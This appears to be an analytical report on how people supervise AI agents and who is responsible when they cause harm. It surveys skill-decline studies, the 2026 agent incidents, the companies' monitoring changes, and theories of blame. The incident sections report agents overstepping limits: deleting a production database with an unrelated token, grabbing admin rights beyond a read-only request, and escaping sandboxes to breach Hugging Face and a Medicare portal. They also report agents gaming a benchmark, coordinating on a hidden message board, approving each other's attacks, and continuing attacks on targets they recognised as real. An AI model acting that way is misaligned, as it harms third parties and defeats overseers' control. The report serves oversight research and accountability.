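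In both experiments, people worked in 2024 with GPT-4 or GPT-4o on short creative tasks, and neither the agent nor the chat tool could do much damage. In a more recent experiment on teams with approval steps, *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) ran 1,482 sessions of data-analysis work, but used software to simulate the human team members. Adding members could lower a team's performance when nothing coordinated their work. Performance improved, most clearly in teams of three, when the team had a shared memory and certain actions needed approval from a designated member. This supports naming in advance who approves what. But simulated people don't get tired, bored or worried about a deadline, so the experiment probably overstates how well the approval step works.

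### Why skill decides whether a supervisor helps

The bird and hotel-review results suggest that a person improves on an AI only while the person is good at the task. Programming offers a similar contrast. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues described earlier, advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of an agent's silent defects and beginners 17 per cent. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 changes right, and that any reviewer, skilled or not, spoils 3 per cent of the good ones by insisting on a mistaken correction. The 90 and the 3 per cent are invented:

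```
                              advanced     beginner
faulty changes                   10           10
faults fixed                    5.7          1.7
good changes spoiled            2.7          2.7
net effect per 100 changes     +3.0         −1.0
```

A reviewer who slipped from the left-hand column to the right would stop improving the agent's work and start making it slightly worse. People might not notice, because the reviewer would still be approving and correcting changes every day.

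In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge described how this can happen. The more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises the work and follows what is going on, so the operator is least prepared when a person has to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising AI agents makes people worse at supervising in the same way.

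### Learning less with AI

Experts can lose the skills they need to supervise through lack of practice, and beginners who always delegate may never acquire them.

The best measured evidence here concerns beginners. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided software engineers into two groups and had them write two features with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the 52 participants were mostly junior and had all used Python at least weekly for over a year. One group had an AI assistant, which The Decoder reports was based on GPT-4o, and the other had documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz they knew was coming.

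The group with AI averaged 50 per cent on the quiz, compared with 67 per cent for the group without it. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance, so on average they learned less without clearly saving time. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the part of programming closest to checking an agent's work.

With so few participants, the size of the effect is uncertain. If the groups were equal in size, the published figures imply a 95 per cent interval of about 4 to 30 percentage points. The quiz measured what people learned in a single session with a chat assistant, not the effect of working with agents for a year. An agent that writes whole features would leave its user less to work out, so the effect could well be larger, but this experiment didn't test that. Anthropic sells coding agents, so it had no commercial reason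 to want this result.

How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. Participants who asked it follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked conceptual questions while writing the code themselves showed a better understanding of the library. They chose to work that way, so they may have been more curious engineers to begin with. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea that all use of AI weakens learning.

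### Losing skills already learned

For people who already have the skill, Mitchell and colleagues cite research reporting fading skills, weaker critical thinking and poorer recognition of abnormal cases among users of automation. Some of this evidence is indirect. One study they cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but it measured brain activity during the task, not whether the writers became worse at catching errors. They also cite experienced developers who assume that an agent will follow its plan, or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers can have these bad habits without having lost any ability. To show a loss, researchers would have to test the same supervisors before and after a long period of delegating, and compare them with colleagues who kept doing the work.

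Mitchell and colleagues suggest a way the decline could reinforce itself. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on users' approval, and a tired or inattentive user may approve a plan because it reads well. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are easy to approve but give the next user less to examine. Each step is plausible and could happen without anyone at the company intending the result, but the paper presents the loop only as a possibility and does not measure it.

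They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for a user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a multi-step plan is under way. They expect agents to change faster than people can adjust. The difference between judging a page and following a running plan shows that adaptation will be harder, but not that it won't happen. Some users did change how they work, moving from approving every action to interrupting, but it is unclear whether that made them better supervisors.

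### Practice, rotation and separate roles

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to maintain supervisors' skills deliberately. Three of their proposals fall to the employer:

- Supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, so that somebody in the organisation can still judge the agent's work.
- They rotate between tasks, or between assisted and unassisted versions of one task.
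- The person who approves an agent's work is not someone who benefits from its approval. An engineer with a target for merged changes, for example, would not approve changes from their own agents.

Mitchell and colleagues report no trial of any of these with people who supervise agents, and they call for evaluation. Evidence from other studies is suggestive at best. Shen and Tamkin's engineers learned more about a software library when they worked without AI, but that is different from keeping up a skill they already had. Kotalwar and colleagues' simulated teams did better when a designated member was responsible for approval, but those teams also had shared memory, and the simulated approvers had no bonus at stake, as human approvers might.

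They also propose planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor notices, an idea with somewhat more evidence to support it. This would measure the decline as well as counter it. If the company told supervisors afterwards what they had missed, they would also get the kind of feedback that was associated with better results in the re-analysis of the 2024 papers. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance. An employer could use the scores to rate staff, and supervisors who know that might start hunting for planted errors instead of reading the work.

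Planted errors would also let a large company test whether practice helps. It could randomly assign half its reviewers to spend one day a month working without AI and count the defects that each half finds some months later. Suppose reviewers normally find 39 per cent, the overall rate in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, and the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 50 per cent:

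```
defects per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.39 × 0.61 + 0.50 × 0.50)
                    ---------------------------------------------   ≈  316
                                  (0.50 − 0.39)²
```

With 50 reviewers in each half, each person would need six or seven planted defects, and somewhat more in practice because results from the same person tend to be similar. A monthly day of practice would take about 5 per cent of each reviewer's time, which is worth it if the practice works.

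### Does a supervisor need to be able to do the work?

Losing skill at the work itself may not matter, because supervising may call for different skills. A supervisor has to set limits, know how the agent tends to fail, and decide what to check. On this view, a programmer who forgets the details of a library no longer needs them for the job. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming*, likewise treat working with AI as something that requires its own training.

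Some experimental evidence fits this view. In Ju and Aral's experiment, human teams were more productive when they exchanged more social messages, while people working with an agent produced better advertisements when more of their messages were about the task. These are correlations, but they suggest that directing an agent is partly a separate skill. The Procter & Gamble workshops also showed that the ability to produce good ideas and the ability to pick the best one can change in opposite directions.

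Other evidence suggests that supervisors still need to know the work itself. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, skilled programmers found more silent defects, but participants who were used to AI agents did not. Shen and Tamkin's quiz provides more direct evidence. It focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which the researchers considered most important for overseeing code written by AI. The group with AI therefore fell behind in the skills needed for supervision, not only in recalling details that an agent could supply.

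The skill a supervisor needs probably depends on the decision. Someone approving the clean-up of old branches mainly needs to know whose branches they are and whether anyone still wants them. A project manager who has never written a deletion command could know that better than the programmer who asked for the clean-up. But a reviewer looking for a silent defect in 61 lines of code has to see what the code will do on an input that nobody has tried.

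## Where did supervision fail in the incidents of 2026?

In most of the best-known incidents of 2026, the people who could have stopped the agent did not know what it was doing, sometimes because nobody had looked at records their company already held. Lack of skill does not explain these incidents. An experienced developer was watching when a coding agent deleted his company's database in April, and the other incidents in this section began at AI companies that employ security staff and study how agents misbehave.

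### Permissions wider than the task

On 24 April, Jeremy Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, gave a routine job to a coding agent made by Cursor and running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (Aquino, 2026, *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*). The agent was working in staging, a copy of a system kept for testing, when it found that its login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token (a kind of password for software) from a file unrelated to the task. Nine seconds later, PocketOS had lost its backups and its production database, which held its customers' reservations.

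Crane had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration, but like the "confirm before acting" that failed to protect a researcher's email, these were only instructions. The token was the control that mattered, and it allowed every operation Railway offered, including deletion. The staging and production volumes also had the same name. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway carried out deletions on a single request, without asking for confirmation, and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Neither article mentions anyone checking beforehand what the token could do.

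Crane was a human on the loop and saw the incident unfold on his screen, but he understood it only when texts began to arrive about systems going down. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a command, work out which database it affects and interrupt. Either of two safeguards would have protected the data without anyone watching the agent: a token that worked only in staging, or a rule at Railway requiring a person to confirm the deletion of a production volume.

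A delay before a deletion becomes final gives people time to reverse a mistake, though it doesn't prevent one. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on 27 April. Railway also broadened its policy of holding deleted data for 48 hours. Most of the story comes from Crane, who had reason to stress his suppliers' failings more than his own, but Railway's changes suggest that he was right about the missing safeguards.

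### A test environment nobody had verified

Before releasing a model, AI companies test how well it can break into computer systems, so they know which safeguards it needs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to find secret information hidden on another machine in a simulated network. Developers switch off the safeguards that would normally block this kind of work, so the closed environment becomes the main thing keeping the agent away from real systems.

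Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that an evaluation environment run for Anthropic by Irregular, an outside security firm, was connected to the internet. The prompt stated that the agent had no internet access, but the two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither knew that the machines were connected. In six runs, the earliest of them in April, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. In the most serious case, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, and agents obtained some of that company's credentials and reached several hundred rows of its production data. In another case, an agent published a harmful software package on a public registry, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

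The prompt contributed because it described the environment instead of setting a limit. An agent told that it has "no internet access" has grounds to treat any system it reaches as part of the exercise. But the prompt does not excuse everything the models did. In all four runs against the company with the shared name, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Only an unreleased research model stopped after recognising a real target.

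Anthropic could have learned of all this from its own records. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that it monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began a full review. By the next day it had found all three incidents among 141,006 runs.

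Sampling is a poor way to find six runs in so many. If a company reviews a random share *p* of its transcripts and recognises every bad one it reads, its chance of finding at least one of the six is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − p)^6

p =  5%     chance = 26%
p = 10%     chance = 47%
p = 39%     chance = 95%
```

Anthropic has not said what share of runs it sampled. Even finding one of the six runs in the sample would not have uncovered everything, because four of them reached the same organisation. Testing whether the machines could reach the internet before the first run would have been less work than sampling and probably more reliable.

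A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar notes that the earliest incident went undetected for roughly three months and that nothing in the company's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught it. That is a fair reading, since another company's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search. When Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, it could reach only two of them at first, and neither had detected the activity.

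Anthropic's explanation of the cause has changed. On 30 July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. A month later it blamed both, because the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. If the later view is right, sealing the network is necessary, but the model may still continue an attack that it has recognised as real.

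Google appears to have had a similar incident. *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news report from bzh.life, says that Google's Gemini model gained access to three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. The report calls this the first known case of its kind, although Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April. It does not explain which control failed, who noticed or whether Google told the companies.

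### Warnings that did not stop the work

Anthropic began its search after a disclosure about Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into parts of the platform, ran their own code on dozens of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents were trying to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. The agents looked for the answers elsewhere and shared what they found on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. The unsolved tasks made up 93 per cent of those they discussed there.

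OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and many of its workloads had no direct internet access. However, the agents could reach a shared service that supplied software packages, and they used previously unknown flaws in that service to get online. Permissions were too wide here as well. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, many research workloads used the same credential for the service, which let agents in separate tests leave each other messages without exploiting any flaw.

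Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI received several warnings before the agents reached their victim:

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they should not have | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
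| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the package service | They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI began stopping the evaluations and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. People correctly traced the activity to its source but let the run continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A faster alert would not have helped the responders here. They needed to know what the team in May had seen and to have a rule for when to stop a run.

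The agents sometimes accepted approval from each other. One hesitated because the attack on Hugging Face seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. No person had approved anything. This is a more dangerous form of the problem in which a subagent's reviewer mistakes another agent's instruction for the user's consent.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but it is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch the next incident, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from its investigation to improve the monitors' detection of this kind of behaviour.

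Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. The alert on 19 July concerned actions against OpenAI's infrastructure that played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its agents' likely involvement on 20 July and published its first disclosure a day later. Hugging Face's investigation had by then found the address of OpenAI's package service, so the connection might have been discovered anyway.

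Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that, apart from the redactions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the researchers' conclusions. But Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the explanation of why nobody stopped the run comes largely from OpenAI itself.

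### Late notification

While searching its records after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found an earlier incident in Australia. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent in an internal test was researching public spending on medicine. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The portal held totals and averages, not patients' records. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information, but the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

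The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company has not made clear what limits it had set on the agent's interactions with outside websites. The portal had refused the agent, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The refusals seem to have raised no alarm, and Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

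Documents that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November show how long each step took. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates:

```
19 June        the agent breaks into the portal
                    54 days
12 August      OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date
                    29 days
10 September   OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare
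                    5 days
15 September   Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes
               the portal offline
                    4 days
19 September   the prime minister's office and Australia's
               AI Safety Institute learn of it
```

The first delay is the same failure as in Anthropic's evaluations. OpenAI had a record of the run but did not examine it until a different incident gave the company a reason to. The portal's flaw stayed open for 88 days after the agent found it, and OpenAI knew of it for at least the last 34. Anyone else could have used it in that time.

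ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts". At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, conceded that the company should have told those affected much sooner, even with partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* also reports that OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents and was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data. That workload may explain part of the delay, but Anthropic notified its evaluation partner and two of the three organisations within three days of finding its incidents. OpenAI itself had told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection.

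The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI's email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia rated the incident "low" in impact and spent several days confirming the flaw before it told ministers. The AI Safety Institute heard only after a ministerial staffer suggested telling it, reasoning that "we will get asked when they were advised". A company that reports an agent's break-in should therefore contact a named official as well as a mailbox, and agencies should decide in advance who that official is.

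Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. Ministers had first said that the agent's contact with three other government sites looked normal, but by the hearing OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites. People whose systems an agent enters may be able to find out only through the company that runs the agent.

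### Three harmful actions that software stopped

Automated review has also prevented harm. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code in auto mode by default, and the company describes three actions that its reviewer blocked internally.

In the first incident, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the second, an agent in a long session tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods, which are units of running software. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Each time, the agent then found a safer route or checked with the user.

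The billing case most resembles PocketOS, because in both an agent reached for far more authority than its task required. The automated reviewer in the billing case assessed the action before it ran, so nobody had to spot the problem within seconds. This doesn't show that the reviewer would have saved PocketOS's database, since Crane was using Cursor's agent rather than Claude Code. Anthropic and OpenAI had deliberately left such safeguards out of their tests to measure what their models could do. The incidents are therefore mostly evidence about running agents without an automated reviewer, not about how often such a reviewer fails.

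Comparing the incidents with the three successes does not give a failure rate either. Anthropic picked the successes for an announcement promoting auto mode and did not say how many similar blocks it had to choose from. The failures became public because a founder posted about one and companies searched their records for others. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 give a rate of about one in 23,500, but that rate applies to hacking tests without the usual safeguards and does not measure how often a coding agent does harm in ordinary work.

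### What the companies changed

The table separates what the companies say they have done from what they were still building or planning. For Anthropic and OpenAI, it mostly reflects their statements from late August. The middle column lists changes that the companies say are in place, but outsiders may not have tested them.

| Company | Says it has done | Still in progress or planned |
|---|---|---|
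| Railway | Recovered PocketOS's data; broadened delayed deletion | Not known |
| Anthropic | Deployed a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment; moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation; resumed evaluations under new rules | Review of the training environments that remain paused; an updated classifier for some of them; a review by METR |
| OpenAI | Removed the package service from the affected research environment; required monitoring for its stronger models in training and tests that use tools; connected monitors to alerts that page staff | Wider isolation of research work; clearer rules on who can stop a run; automatic shutdown when nobody responds |

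OpenAI's monitors now examine sequences of activity as well as individual tool calls and the model's reasoning. Sequences matter because single steps can look harmless. For example, a file that one agent leaves in a package service is unremarkable until other agents begin to reply to it. The monitoring requirement covers training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For the more capable Astra models, it also covers all other tool use. As of August, OpenAI had not yet met its goal of monitoring every workload connected to tools.

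A monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alerts, which was the problem in June. Of the changes OpenAI has announced, the one that most directly addresses this is a new rule for the most severe alerts. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. If the alert on 27 June had counted as severe under this rule, the staff on call would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it.

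The new rule still relies on people to recognise a false alarm. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. A 30-minute limit could encourage the same mistake. Thirty minutes is also far too long when a deletion takes nine seconds. For fast actions, Anthropic's new classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

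Anthropic also wrote rules for outside firms that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The firms should keep the sandbox off the internet by default, verify this before every evaluation, and have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins. They should also confirm that each task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other routes. In their prompts, they should tell the agent not to use the internet rather than say it has no access. Anthropic says it has resumed external evaluations with these practices and follows them itself. It has also added a pre-release test that puts a model in a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution.

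Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, paused some training, and that Anthropic's pause lasted several weeks. Anthropic had restarted most of its work by 31 August, while OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. The pauses gave staff time to install controls, but whether the pauses made later training safer depends on how well those controls work.

Outside scrutiny had made less progress. The six-day investigation at OpenAI is complete, but it was a single visit with a narrow scope. Anthropic had not yet carried out its plan to embed outside evaluators when Ghaffary reported it in September.

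An email among the tabled Australian documents cites news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days once they were ready for disclosure, or within 12 if they needed minor investigation. These targets apply to public reports, and OpenAI could still take a long time to decide that an incident is ready. Australia is considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome such a law.

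The table below puts the same questions to each case. It leaves out Google's incident, for which almost every answer would be "unknown".

| | PocketOS | Anthropic's evaluations | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which control was meant to apply? | Written safety instructions; the token set no useful limit | A test environment closed to the internet | A sandbox with restricted internet access | The portal's own access limits; OpenAI's controls are unknown |
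| Who had checked it? | Unknown | Nobody had verified that it was closed | OpenAI, which missed flaws in a shared service | Unknown |
| Who could see what the agent was doing? | Crane, as it happened | Apparently nobody at the time; Anthropic had transcripts | Staff who received alerts; no monitor read the agents' reasoning | Unknown at the time; OpenAI had records |
| Who could stop it? | Crane, in principle, but he had nine seconds | Anthropic; Irregular's authority is unknown | OpenAI's on-call staff | OpenAI; which staff is unknown |
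| How long before someone noticed? | Almost at once; exact time unknown | About three months for the earliest incident | OpenAI had warnings from late May, but took about nine days to connect the break-in to its agents | Up to 54 days |
| Who was told, and when? | The public, about 30 hours later; when PocketOS told its customers is unknown | Irregular and two organisations, three days after discovery; the date for the third is unknown | Hugging Face, on the day OpenAI made the connection; the public, a day later | Services Australia, at least 29 days after OpenAI recorded it; the prime minister's office, nine days after that |

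## Who is responsible when a supervised agent causes harm?

In the incidents of 2026, the person who could have stopped an agent was often not the person who had set its limits or the one who had to repair the damage. That makes it hard to say who was responsible, and "responsible" has at least four meanings.

A person causes harm if it would not have happened without something they did or failed to do. A driver whose brakes fail without warning causes a crash in this sense but is not to blame for it. A person is to blame only if they knew, or should have known, what could happen and could have acted differently. A person is liable if the law makes them pay compensation or accept a punishment. In many countries an employer has to pay for an employee's careless mistake even if the employer did nothing wrong. A person may also have to explain what happened, as a hospital director does after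 a surgical error she took no part in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that people expect such an explanation whenever something goes wrong, and that complex systems make it harder to decide who was responsible.

Someone who approves a harmful action has helped to cause it. Whether they are also to blame, liable or obliged to explain depends on what they knew and what they could change.

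### Matthias's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap exists when harm occurs and no person had enough control over it to answer for it fairly. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued in 2004 that learning machines would open such gaps more and more often. His argument has six steps:

1. A person is fairly responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
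2. With an ordinary machine, somebody usually has that control. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so the operator answers for harm when the machine works as described, and the manufacturer answers when it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its behaviour as it runs, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. People often can't supervise it either, because it is too fast, has more information than they do, or would cost too much to watch.
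5. Nobody therefore has enough control over its particular actions to be fairly responsible for them.
6. Society will not give such machines up, because it needs them for tasks that simpler machines can't do. The gap is here to stay unless morality and law change.

In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns an office tower's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it was built. Matthias also considers whether a person could check a machine's decisions and take responsibility for them. He rejects this for a machine that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a pathologist, because the machine would not be needed if an expert were available to check it. Companies with AI agents face a milder version of the problem. They have people who can check the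 agent's actions, but the agent saves little time if checking each action takes as long as doing it.

The third step still holds for today's agents, but for a different reason from the one Matthias gave. A language model does not normally learn while it works, so a vendor can test the same model that its customers will use. But the model's actions still depend on every file and message it processes, so no vendor can predict each action.

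The fifth step is easier to dispute because it depends on control over each action being the only control that counts. A vendor can measure how many deletions its automated reviewer misses and tell its customers, even though it can't predict which ones. The company that uses the agent decides whether the agent can reach live data. Passi and Singh similarly argue that builders and deployers share responsibility for supervision, since builders determine what users can inspect and deployers determine whether users have the time and authority to act.

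Matthias partly concedes the point in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. In another footnote, he dismisses statistical knowledge as "not a guarantee against errors". He is right that it isn't, but people can be answerable without a guarantee. A company that knows an error rate can decide whether to accept the risk, how much access to allow and how much money to set aside for accidents.

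The reply closes only part of the gap. Suppose a vendor tested its product honestly and a company limited the agent sensibly, but a rare failure still destroyed something valuable. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody is in Matthias's example of a technician who loses a remotely controlled vehicle in a sandstorm on Mars. Somebody can still compensate the victims and explain the failure. But when nobody is to blame, people tend to blame whoever was nearest.

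### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gave this tendency its name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began.

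In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot returned control to the pilots, who pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that ice could block these sensors and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

Elish argues that these operators receive more blame than their degree of control warrants, not that they made no mistakes. Under a long-standing US rule, the pilot in command is directly responsible for an aircraft and has final authority over it. That made sense when the pilot controlled everything, but the pilot is still held responsible now that software and its designers share that control.

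The closest precedent for supervising an agent is the 2018 case in which a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, and video showed her looking down shortly before the impact. The software also failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) accepts that the driver was negligent but notes that she alone carried criminal liability. She pleaded guilty, and prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit. The nearest operator may also become what the paper calls a "liability sink", often because they are the easiest to sue.

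Blame does not always fall this way. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish says this was because investigators had found the fault by the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, and because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned. An employee who approves an agent's action is in a worse position than those technicians, because a hurried investigator can find the employee's name, the time and the word "approved" in the log within minutes and blame them.

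Elish chose her cases to illustrate a concept, and people have argued for decades about who did what in them. The cases show that the pattern occurs, but not how often.

### How people assign blame in experiments

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge a story in which money disappears from hacked bank accounts. They varied how much the AI had decided for itself, and participants rated the blame for each party from 0 to 100:

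| What happened in the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and the AI chose to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The paper gives slightly inconsistent counts of its participants (159 recruited, 162 analysed), but that could hardly produce differences this large.

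The results do not clearly contradict Elish, even though people blamed the AI more whenever it had chosen the method. The user in the last row had asked for neither the money nor the hacking, yet received almost as much blame as the user who had asked for money. People seem to assign a fair amount of blame to whoever was using the system, whatever that person did. Readers of the stories also knew exactly what each party had contributed, whereas Elish's crumple zones form in the days after an accident, when the public knows little beyond who was at the controls.

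In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the AI's developer to the story. Participants judged the developer a strong cause of the harm and the user less of a cause than when the story left the developer out, while their view of the AI did not change. An accident report that describes what the vendor and the managers did may therefore reduce the blame that falls on the user.

People also distinguish between kinds of responsibility. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each about bail decisions. Participants blamed AI and human decision-makers to a similar degree for the same task and expected both to justify their decisions. But they held humans more responsible for present and future duties. This is sensible, since an AI blamed for harm can't compensate anyone or lose its job.

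*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how responsible supervisors themselves feel for harm. In it, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Depending on the group, software left them six, four, two or one of six possible actions, and they had seven seconds in each emergency to choose one or reject them all. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People left with one action felt less responsible for the crash than those in the other groups, while people with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

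The single option resembles an approval prompt, where the agent proposes one action and the person accepts or refuses it. People in that group refused in 22 of about 700 decisions. The comparison is imperfect because refusing did nothing to save the drone, whereas refusing a deletion keeps the data. The group also made the best decisions, since the one action the software left them was always the right one in the first nine emergencies. Faas and colleagues ask why a company should require a human supervisor at all if performance improves only once that person has no real choice. Feeling responsible also differs from being responsible, so someone who approves prompts without thinking may feel innocent but still be partly at fault.

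None of these experiments asked outsiders to judge a person who had approved an agent's harmful action. Researchers could easily do this by describing the same approval to two groups, telling only one of them that it was the employee's 60th that day, and comparing how much each group blamed the employee.

### The 60th prompt

In an invented case, an employee of a furniture retailer asks an agent to remove duplicate customer records. The agent requests permission to run a script on the customer database. An automated reviewer, built by a vendor, lets the request through. A rule written by the company's administrator then sends it to the employee because it involves a deletion. It is her 60th prompt of the day, and she approves it. The script treats relatives at the same address as duplicates and deletes the records of 4,000 real customers, 300 of whom were waiting for refunds.

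| | What they knew | What they could see | What they could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | The agent was removing duplicates | The command and a one-line summary, but not the records | Whether this script ran |
| Administrator | The agent could delete live data | Every approval in the log, with its time | The agent's access, the rules and the contents of the prompt |
| Vendor | How often its reviewer missed harmful actions in tests | The request sent to the reviewer | The reviewer, but not the company's rules |
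| Managers | The workload and the deadline | Whatever they asked the administrator to report | Staffing, deadlines and whether to use the agent |

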